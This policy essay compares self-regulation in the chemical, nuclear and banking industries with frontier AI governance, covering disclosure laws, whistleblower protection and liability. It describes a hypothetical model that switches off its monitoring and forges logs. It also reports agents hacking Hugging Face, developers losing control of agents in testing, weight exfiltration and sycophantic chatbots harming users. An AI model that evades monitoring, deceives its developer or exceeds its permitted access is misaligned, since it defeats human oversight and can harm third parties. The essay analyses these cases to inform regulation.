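A company can change its own safety policy more easily than rules it shares with its competitors. In industry self-regulation, companies agree on a common code of conduct, usually through a trade association, and try to hold one another to it. American chemical makers and nuclear utilities both did this after serious accidents. British banks before 2008 differ because they had a public regulator with legal powers, though it regulated them lightly.

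Companies have a reason to join a self-regulation scheme when outsiders judge them as a group. One company's accident can then bring strict laws for all of them, so each gains if the others are careful. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways such a scheme can go wrong. Careless companies may join to look like careful ones (adverse selection), members may do less than they promised (moral hazard), and companies may enjoy the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it (free riding). Optimists think embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of know-how can overcome these problems without formal penalties.

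### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a program called Responsible Care, and the main US trade association adopted it a few years later. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

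The American version had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. A company could satisfy the code on pollution by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

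*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked, using the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the government. The data covered 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product, and scored it by how far its actual emissions differed from the prediction.

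Chemical companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. Members' environmental scores improved more slowly than non-members' after the program began. King and Lenox call this result "weakly supported" because the gap was small and stopped being statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. They are more confident that members did not improve faster than non-members. After 1990, the annual rate at which companies cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

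There are innocent explanations for some of this. If members reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did, they would have looked dirtier by comparison than they were. The whole industry also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members were making reductions too.

The evidence on accidents is more favorable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in the self-regulation program prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Perhaps members took advice on accidents more seriously because an explosion also wrecks their own plants.

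An industry representative said in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002) that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, every member also needed certification from an independent auditor. The American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification* describes audits at headquarters and individual facilities, with renewal every three years.

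Certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification was introduced and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. This is probably because the auditors certify a company's management system and don't set a limit on its emissions. Anthropic's promised outside review of its procedures has the same weakness.

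Responsible Care may still have given chemical companies the protection for their reputation that they wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies more after a major industry crisis, and that this harm shrank after the industry set up the program. A scheme that protects an industry's reputation can help private control survive politically even if it does little to reduce the danger.

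### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American nuclear utility. Within nine months, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the classic account of INPO's success. The title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst-run plant could shut down even the best-run one.

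The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported in 2011 that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it considered as a model for offshore drilling, sent teams of about 20 people to inspect each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks on site and about a month on preparation and review. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the operators they inspected.

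INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and revealed everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The utilities' mutual insurance company also charged plants with poor grades higher premiums, and it would probably have dropped a utility that left INPO.

INPO had no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did. It licensed plants, kept its own inspectors at them and could order them to close. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a 1991 report by Congress's investigative arm, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. According to King and Lenox, Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Devanney, a blogger, gives more credit to insurance,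 because the utilities effectively insured one another against accidents. The two explanations are compatible, because a utility that ignored INPO had reason to fear both the NRC and its insurers.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of what INPO could do alone. In December 1984, INPO warned the utility's leaders that performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant its lowest grade, and the managers were defensive. The plant kept running until the NRC closed it on March 31, 1987. This history comes from a letter by INPO's president, which the utility forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

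The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the closure. But *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello 1988), a paper by the NRC's top staff official, traces the order to information the NRC received that month that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had much more influence once the plant was shut and the utility needed the NRC's permission to restart it. INPO convened an industry panel that condemned the utility's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

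The nuclear industry's safety record did improve. The oil spill commission reports that the industry reduced its "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their 1980s level, and that automatic emergency shutdowns became much less common. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed, because every utility belonged to it and the NRC was regulating them all at the same time. The NRC was not always strict, either. POGO, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that since 1984 the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring anything of operators.

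INPO also kept its reports from the public. Its officials argued that publicity would make utilities less candid and more concerned with meeting the minimum. That is plausible, but the secrecy also left the public less informed. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already told the industry privately.

### British banks

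The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks before the financial crisis, had the legal powers that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) lacked. Even so, during 2008 the government nationalized Northern Rock, took over much of Bradford & Bingley, and bought a majority stake in Royal Bank of Scotland.

The government asked Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, to explain what had gone wrong. According to The Global Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes the Turner Review* (2009), Turner identified three underlying causes: imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and serious gaps in the rules on banks' capital and liquidity. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, and liquidity is its ability to pay what it owes on time. An exaggerated faith in rational, self-correcting markets lay behind all three causes. Turner recommended that supervisors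 look at the whole financial system as well as individual firms.

That advice applies to AI too, because risks that look small at each company can add up. The Financial Services Authority's *The Turner Review* (2009) also lists "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths" among the things that went wrong. AI developers who rely on test scores could make a similar mistake.

*FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation* reports that Turner told members of Parliament the FSA had been under political pressure to use a light touch, and that doing so had been a mistake. At the same hearing, Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England, said the Bank had had no powers to act. Both men had reason to defend their institutions, but if Turner was right, a credible regulator needs both legal powers and companies that believe politicians will let it use them.

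American regulators had gone further in 2004, when the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The commission's chairman ended the program four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to assess what a sharp fall in house prices would do to them.

| | US chemicals | US nuclear power | British banks before 2008 |
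|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the standard | Trade association | INPO, above the legal minimum set by the NRC | Public regulator |
| Who inspected | The companies themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | INPO and staff from other utilities; separately, the NRC | Public regulator |
| What happened to violators | Gentle pressure | Low grades in front of peers, higher premiums, possible closure by the NRC | Penalties available, but supervision was light |
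| State power behind it | General environmental and safety law | Licensing and shutdown orders | Legal powers, with political pressure for a light touch |
| Result | No faster cuts in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents | Better safety record, cause uncertain | Banking crisis |

### How frontier AI compares

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programs have outside coercion, impartial compliance checks and a forum for changing the rules. Rees's account of INPO adds two more conditions: a small number of companies and a shared reputation. Three industries are too few to prove that any of these conditions is essential, but they suggest where AI developers are well placed to regulate themselves and where they aren't.

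Frontier AI has even fewer companies than nuclear power had. That makes it easier to notice who is cheating, and each company has more to lose if self-regulation fails. But having few companies isn't enough by itself. Self-regulation failed in British finance even though a handful of large banks dominated the industry.

AI developers share a reputation only in part. A severe accident at one of them would probably bring new laws for all, but a rival might also pick up its customers, and so would be reluctant to lend it engineers. Nuclear utilities were more willing to lend each other good engineers because government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility had little to gain from another's troubles.

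This also makes inspection by peers difficult. An engineer from one AI company who spent two weeks inside another could learn very valuable training methods. The oil spill commission reported the same worry about drilling companies, whose technology is less uniform than that of nuclear plants. Independent evaluators with the right expertise would partly solve the problem, but they should also be separate from the industry's lobbyists. In offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator".

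AI companies are weakest on sanctions. They have no mutual insurer that could drop a careless member, and antitrust law limits how far they can punish one another. No US agency licenses frontier models, so an AI industry body modeled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would have no such regulator to back it up. The European Commission comes closer to filling that role because it can fine a developer or make it withdraw a model.

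INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, supplemented a licensing system rather than replacing one, so the best example of self-regulation gives light-touch governance less support than it seems to. Offshore drilling also suggests that regulation matters. From 2004 to 2009, workers in US waters died at more than four times the hourly rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission attributes the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation.

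Even a strong American regulator would not solve the problem of foreign rivals. A Pennsylvania utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a reactor in China, but an American AI developer might lose customers to a Chinese one. An American institute could not inspect the Chinese company without its consent. Foreign developers can join voluntary schemes, as Zhipu did at Seoul, but letting inspectors from rival companies into their laboratories would be a much bigger concession. *The Turner Review* discusses a milder version of this problem in banking under the heading "Global finance without global government".

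AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. Reactors stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, so what inspectors learn at one plant applies at the next and stays useful for years. At the rate METR reported in November, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in the two years between INPO inspections. Peach Bottom ran for 27 months after INPO's first warning, long enough for an AI company to replace its best model several times. Inspectors of AI companies would have to be on site all the time, as the NRC's resident inspectors are at nuclear plants, and somebody would have to be able to act within weeks on what they found.

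## Disclosure rules and protection for whistleblowers

No American agency keeps inspectors inside frontier AI companies, so officials depend mostly on what the companies tell them. Disclosure laws require some of this reporting. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was the first such law for frontier models in the United States. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law lets officials block a model, so both are compatible with light-touch governance.

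### How disclosure is supposed to reduce risk

A company first has to write down and publish how it handles catastrophic risk. The state can then fine the company for breaking its own policy or lying about it. Publication also lets customers, investors, recruits and journalists see what the company has said it will do and press it to follow through, as they do with voluntary promises.

Disclosure rules can fail if a company writes a policy so vague that nothing would violate it. An analysis for the California Assembly points out that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. A company that candidly described weak precautions would probably comply.

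False statements are also hard for outsiders to catch, and the law excuses those a company made reasonably and in good faith. Some of the most useful information goes to a state office in confidence, so customers and investors can't react to it.

A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the company says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. If the legal deadline for reporting runs from discovery, a less careful company gets more time to report because it discovers incidents later.

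### What California and New York require

Both laws apply to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with billions in investment but few sales could therefore build a frontier model without publishing a safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that legislators might then need to pass another law.

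Both laws also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

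New York legislators first passed a different bill, then replaced its text with one modeled closely on California's. Most of the remaining differences are in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject |
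| Report on each new model | Publish by the day of release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Internal use of models (large developers) | Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
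| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Protection for staff | Bans retaliation; large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel | None in the act |

New York also requires something close to registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement of its owners and contacts on file. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office has no power to reject a company whose models look dangerous, so the requirement isn't a license.

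Both laws require a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. This may be their most important provision, because a developer can now be fined for breaking some promises that used to be voluntary. The developer can still change its framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't need an official's approval.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Separating the two documents is a sensible way to avoid legal trouble over aspirations, but the promises that outsiders care about most may then not be legally enforceable.

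### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to define in advance the level of risk they would accept. They send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and, before releasing each model, a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

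The code's deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the company's control
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, so the public sees more of what companies write there than under the European code. Under the code, companies give much of the detail only to the regulator, the AI Office, which can question it. The European approach is probably better for technical arguments that few members of the public could judge, but it depends more on the AI Office having enough capable staff.

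OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way. The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old and it prefers to start with technical talks, so the public may see little of its first interventions.

### An example: a model that never leaves the company

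Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue uses a new model only internally, to write and test code. On Monday, March 1, 2027, when both state laws will be in force, its engineers discover that the model has been switching off the software that monitors it and forging log entries to hide this. Nobody has been hurt, and only people inside the company know about it.

California and New York define a critical safety incident identically. Most kinds require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is a model using deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, which counts without actual harm if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

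The forged logs are clearly deceptive, and nobody was testing for them. But it takes judgment to decide whether they show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the company makes that judgment first.

| What the company finds | California | New York | EU, if the company signed the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Report by March 16 | Report by March 4 | Probably nothing, unless this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
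| It doesn't | No incident report | No incident report | Same |
| It does, and someone may soon die or be badly hurt | Also tell a suitable authority by March 2 | Same | Same |
| The model also copied its weights to an outside server | No separate duty unless someone is hurt | Same | Report by March 6 |

The European column holds only if the AI Act applies. The Act's duties concern models that companies put on the EU market, and it is unclear how far they extend to a model that a company never intends to offer there.

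If the company does report, it has to give the date, its reasons for thinking the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the incident involved internal use. Neither state requires it to stop using the model. The public would not hear about the incident directly, because both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. California's emergency office will publish anonymized summaries once a year, starting in January 2027, so this case would first appear in 2028. New York's annual reports also begin in 2028.

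If the company decides that the incident doesn't qualify, officials might still learn of it from the next summary on internal use. But a company only has to summarize the assessments it has made. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that when a duty to report depends on an assessment with no minimum requirements, a company has a reason to assess less. The framework offers some protection, since it must cover how the company manages models that get around oversight and the company must do what it describes, but a vague framework would offer very little.

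### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported to California. The filings are confidential, the first summary isn't due until January, and the public record consists mostly of disputes.

The earliest allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The two sides disagreed partly about what OpenAI's framework meant, as one would expect when companies write the rules they have to follow.

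The attack on Hugging Face in July was a much bigger test. Soon afterwards, Arnold and Llerena wrote that they doubted state law required OpenAI to report it. They thought the models had arguably deceived their developer, and that OpenAI had not designed its evaluation to elicit an attack on a real company. But an increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to establish, since the attack injured nobody and cost little compared with the harms in the statute.

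California officials reached the same conclusion. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in.

This is a serious failing in a law meant to warn officials before a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in an area such as biology or hacking, or revealed a failure of safety or security. They would also give agencies power to investigate, because officials often can't know which details they need until something has gone wrong.

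A broader rule would cost more and produce many minor reports. It might also discourage companies from looking for problems they would then have to disclose. Arnold and Llerena suggest later deadlines for less urgent cases and letting companies combine and anonymize some reports. This would reduce the workload, but anonymized reports would be less useful to an official deciding which company to question.

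OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another party's security and expose confidential information. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, welcomed the request but found it "a little funny" that the company described itself as a supporter of SB 53. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, which left lawmakers little time to act on it.

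New York may find it easier than California to adapt its reporting rules. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements for information after an incident. SB 53 gives California's emergency office the much narrower power to accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own incident reporting. New York's office could ask for fuller reports, but it probably couldn't change the statutory definition that let the July attack go unreported.

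California sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of the complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

That figure came out of an investigation, not a routine disclosure. The state says that even with subpoenas, it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the investigation. No court has yet ruled on this accusation. But if a state with subpoena power struggles to find out what happened, a "short and plain statement"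 is unlikely to be enough.

### How much the fines matter

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it, and it is negligible for the largest developers. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 80 seconds. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, according to press reports, or $1 million every 40 minutes. At that rate, OpenAI would take in enough to cover New York's $3 million penalty in about two hours.

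| | California, one violation | New York, one repeat violation | EU maximum, 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 revenue | $1 million | $3 million | about $390 million |
| Alphabet, 2025 revenue | $1 million | $3 million | about $12 billion |

Fines for repeated violations could add up to an amount that matters to a company of OpenAI's size. A company that failed to report 80 separate qualifying incidents could owe up to $80 million in California and up to $238 million in New York, where the limit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Such totals are unlikely, however, because the laws define an incident narrowly, and both tie the size of a fine to the severity of the violation.

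A company found to have lied about safety could suffer more from lost contracts and public trust than from the fine. This is the strongest argument for small penalties, but it holds only if someone discovers the lie. In both states only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so a customer or rival who spots a violation has to persuade that office to act.

### Staff as a source of information

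Employees can often see what a company leaves out of its reports. In the example above, an engineer who had read the forged logs would know if managers had played them down. Staff are therefore a valuable check on disclosure, provided they can speak up without losing their jobs.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested shares if they didn't sign agreements never to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections weren't enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks the employees worried about were not yet regulated.

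SB 53 deals with part of that complaint. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities, even if legal, pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

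Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. They need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer outside those roles who happens to notice a problem may have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that protects employees who report suspected violations. SB 53 also does not include journalists or outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

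New York's act has no equivalent section, but the state's general whistleblower law protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI announced on October 9, 2026, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, but it gave few details.

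The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said "talking to METR" was his job. The three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

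Both accounts could be partly right. A company needs to control who sees its security flaws and training methods, and an employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule with good motives. But an evaluator can't do much if the staff who talk to it have to guess which conversations could get them fired. OpenAI could make its case more convincing by letting an independent person examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without the confidential details.

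SB 53 might protect the researchers, depending on facts that are not public. As safety researchers, they may well be covered employees under the act, assuming California employment law applies to them. Protection also depends on what they disclosed and to whom. METR is a private organization without authority over OpenAI's staff, so telling METR about a danger doesn't by itself appear to be a protected disclosure. Telling a manager would be protected if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific, substantial and catastrophic, or that OpenAI was violating the act. Section 1102.5 could also apply if they had told a manager or a government agency about a suspected violation of another law.

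If the fired employees could show that they made a protected disclosure, they would need to prove only that it was more likely than not a contributing factor in their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A proven breach of its information policy might be such a reason, but the company would have to produce much more evidence than it has made public. A judge deciding whether to grant temporary relief would also have to consider whether the firings might frighten other employees into silence.

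## Liability and insurance

Damages can be far larger than the fines in California's and New York's disclosure laws. If a court finds a company responsible for a billion dollars of harm, it can order the company to pay the full amount. Claims for such harm fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Economists have long argued that the prospect of paying damages can achieve much of what detailed regulation does.

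Suppose better monitoring would cut the annual chance of a $2 billion accident at a developer from 2% to 1%, preventing $20 million of expected harm a year. A company that would have to pay for the accident gains by buying the monitoring at any annual cost below $20 million, and no official has to know how it works. The company also has a reason to look for precautions that a rulebook would miss. This is useful because, as Ball complains, officials don't yet know which rules to write for AI. But liability creates these incentives only if the company expects its victims to win in court and collect.

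### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is the usual basis for a claim. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI is similar. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. In many US states, someone who blames a product's design must show that a safer design was feasible, so these cases can resemble negligence cases.

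| Claim | What the claimant must show | Main difficulty with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care caused the injury | Naming a precaution that would have prevented it |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is uncommon and very risky even when done carefully, and that danger caused the injury | Persuading a court that AI development belongs in this category |
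| Product liability | A faulty design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning caused the injury | Persuading a court that the model is a product and has a defect |
| Public nuisance | The defendant unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares | Courts disagree about how far the idea stretches |

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer article, predicts that claimants will find negligence extremely difficult to prove. Under current law, not building the system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution. A company could therefore train an inherently dangerous model as carefully as anyone knows how and owe nothing for the harm it causes.

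Causation is hard to prove when a user commits a crime with the model's help. If a terrorist consults a chatbot and then releases a pathogen, the victims have to show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's fault. The developer can reply that a textbook or a rival's model would have helped just as much. It can also argue that the terrorist's crime, not its conduct, is the legal cause of the deaths. That defense usually fails if the developer should have foreseen the crime, and it is difficult to argue that the crime was unforeseeable when the developer's own frontier safety framework discusses biological weapons.

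A lawsuit over a stalker raises the same issue on a smaller scale. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the plaintiff alleges that the chatbot worsened a user's delusions and helped him plan violence before police arrested him. She is suing for negligence, design defect and failure to warn.

Loss of control is simpler in this respect, because there may be no criminal user to blame. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has also barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though claimants still have to prove the rest of their case.

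### The chatbot cases

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, a company whose users talk with invented characters, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

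The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him explicit instructions, according to the Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. OpenAI responded in court that he had misused the product. Seven more suits followed that November. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". If the plaintiffs can produce those warnings, negligence becomes much easier to prove, since the company would have known about the danger and could have delayed the release.

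States have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed its suit on June 1, 2026, on ten counts that include negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* considers the product claims the most consequential. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that at least eight states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on users. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product and will keep improving it.

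These cases are relatively favorable for claimants because the victims are identifiable and the company's records show what the chatbot wrote. A large developer could also pay most of the damages out of its revenue, which it could not do after a catastrophe.

### When harm exceeds what a company can pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes how people behave when they couldn't pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. They therefore take too little care, and may take up an activity they would avoid if they had to bear all its costs.

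Let *H* be the harm from an accident and *A* the most the company can pay, with *A* smaller than *H*. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the annual chance of an accident without some precaution and *p*<sub>2</sub> the chance with it. The precaution is worthwhile for society if its annual cost is less than (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)*H*, but for a company that considers only damages, it is worthwhile only if that cost is less than (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)*A*.

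Suppose a precaution cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion in damages. Society should be willing to spend up to $5 billion a year on the precaution (0.5% of $1 trillion), but the developer only up to $250 million (0.5% of $50 billion). If the precaution cost $1 billion a year, the developer would turn it down, even though it would prevent $5 billion a year in expected harm.

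That result assumes strict liability. Shavell shows that negligence does better here, provided courts can tell what reasonable care is, because a careful company escapes liability altogether. In this example, a developer that skips the precaution expects to pay 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million a year, so it will spend up to that much on the precaution to avoid liability.

| What the company can pay | Most it would spend under strict liability | Most it would spend under negligence |
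|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million |
| $50 billion | $250 million | $500 million |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Under a negligence rule that worked perfectly, a company that could pay for only half the harm it might cause would still take every worthwhile precaution. This complicates Weil's case for strict liability. Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, and it makes companies consider whether to build a model at all, which negligence mostly doesn't. But a developer with few assets has a stronger incentive to take precautions under negligence, if a judge can identify the precaution it failed to take.

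The calculation may understate how much care companies take. If a company worth $500 billion went bankrupt, its owners would lose the full $500 billion, even if the victims recovered only $50 billion because nobody wanted to buy what was left. The fear of losing customers also gives owners a reason to be careful.

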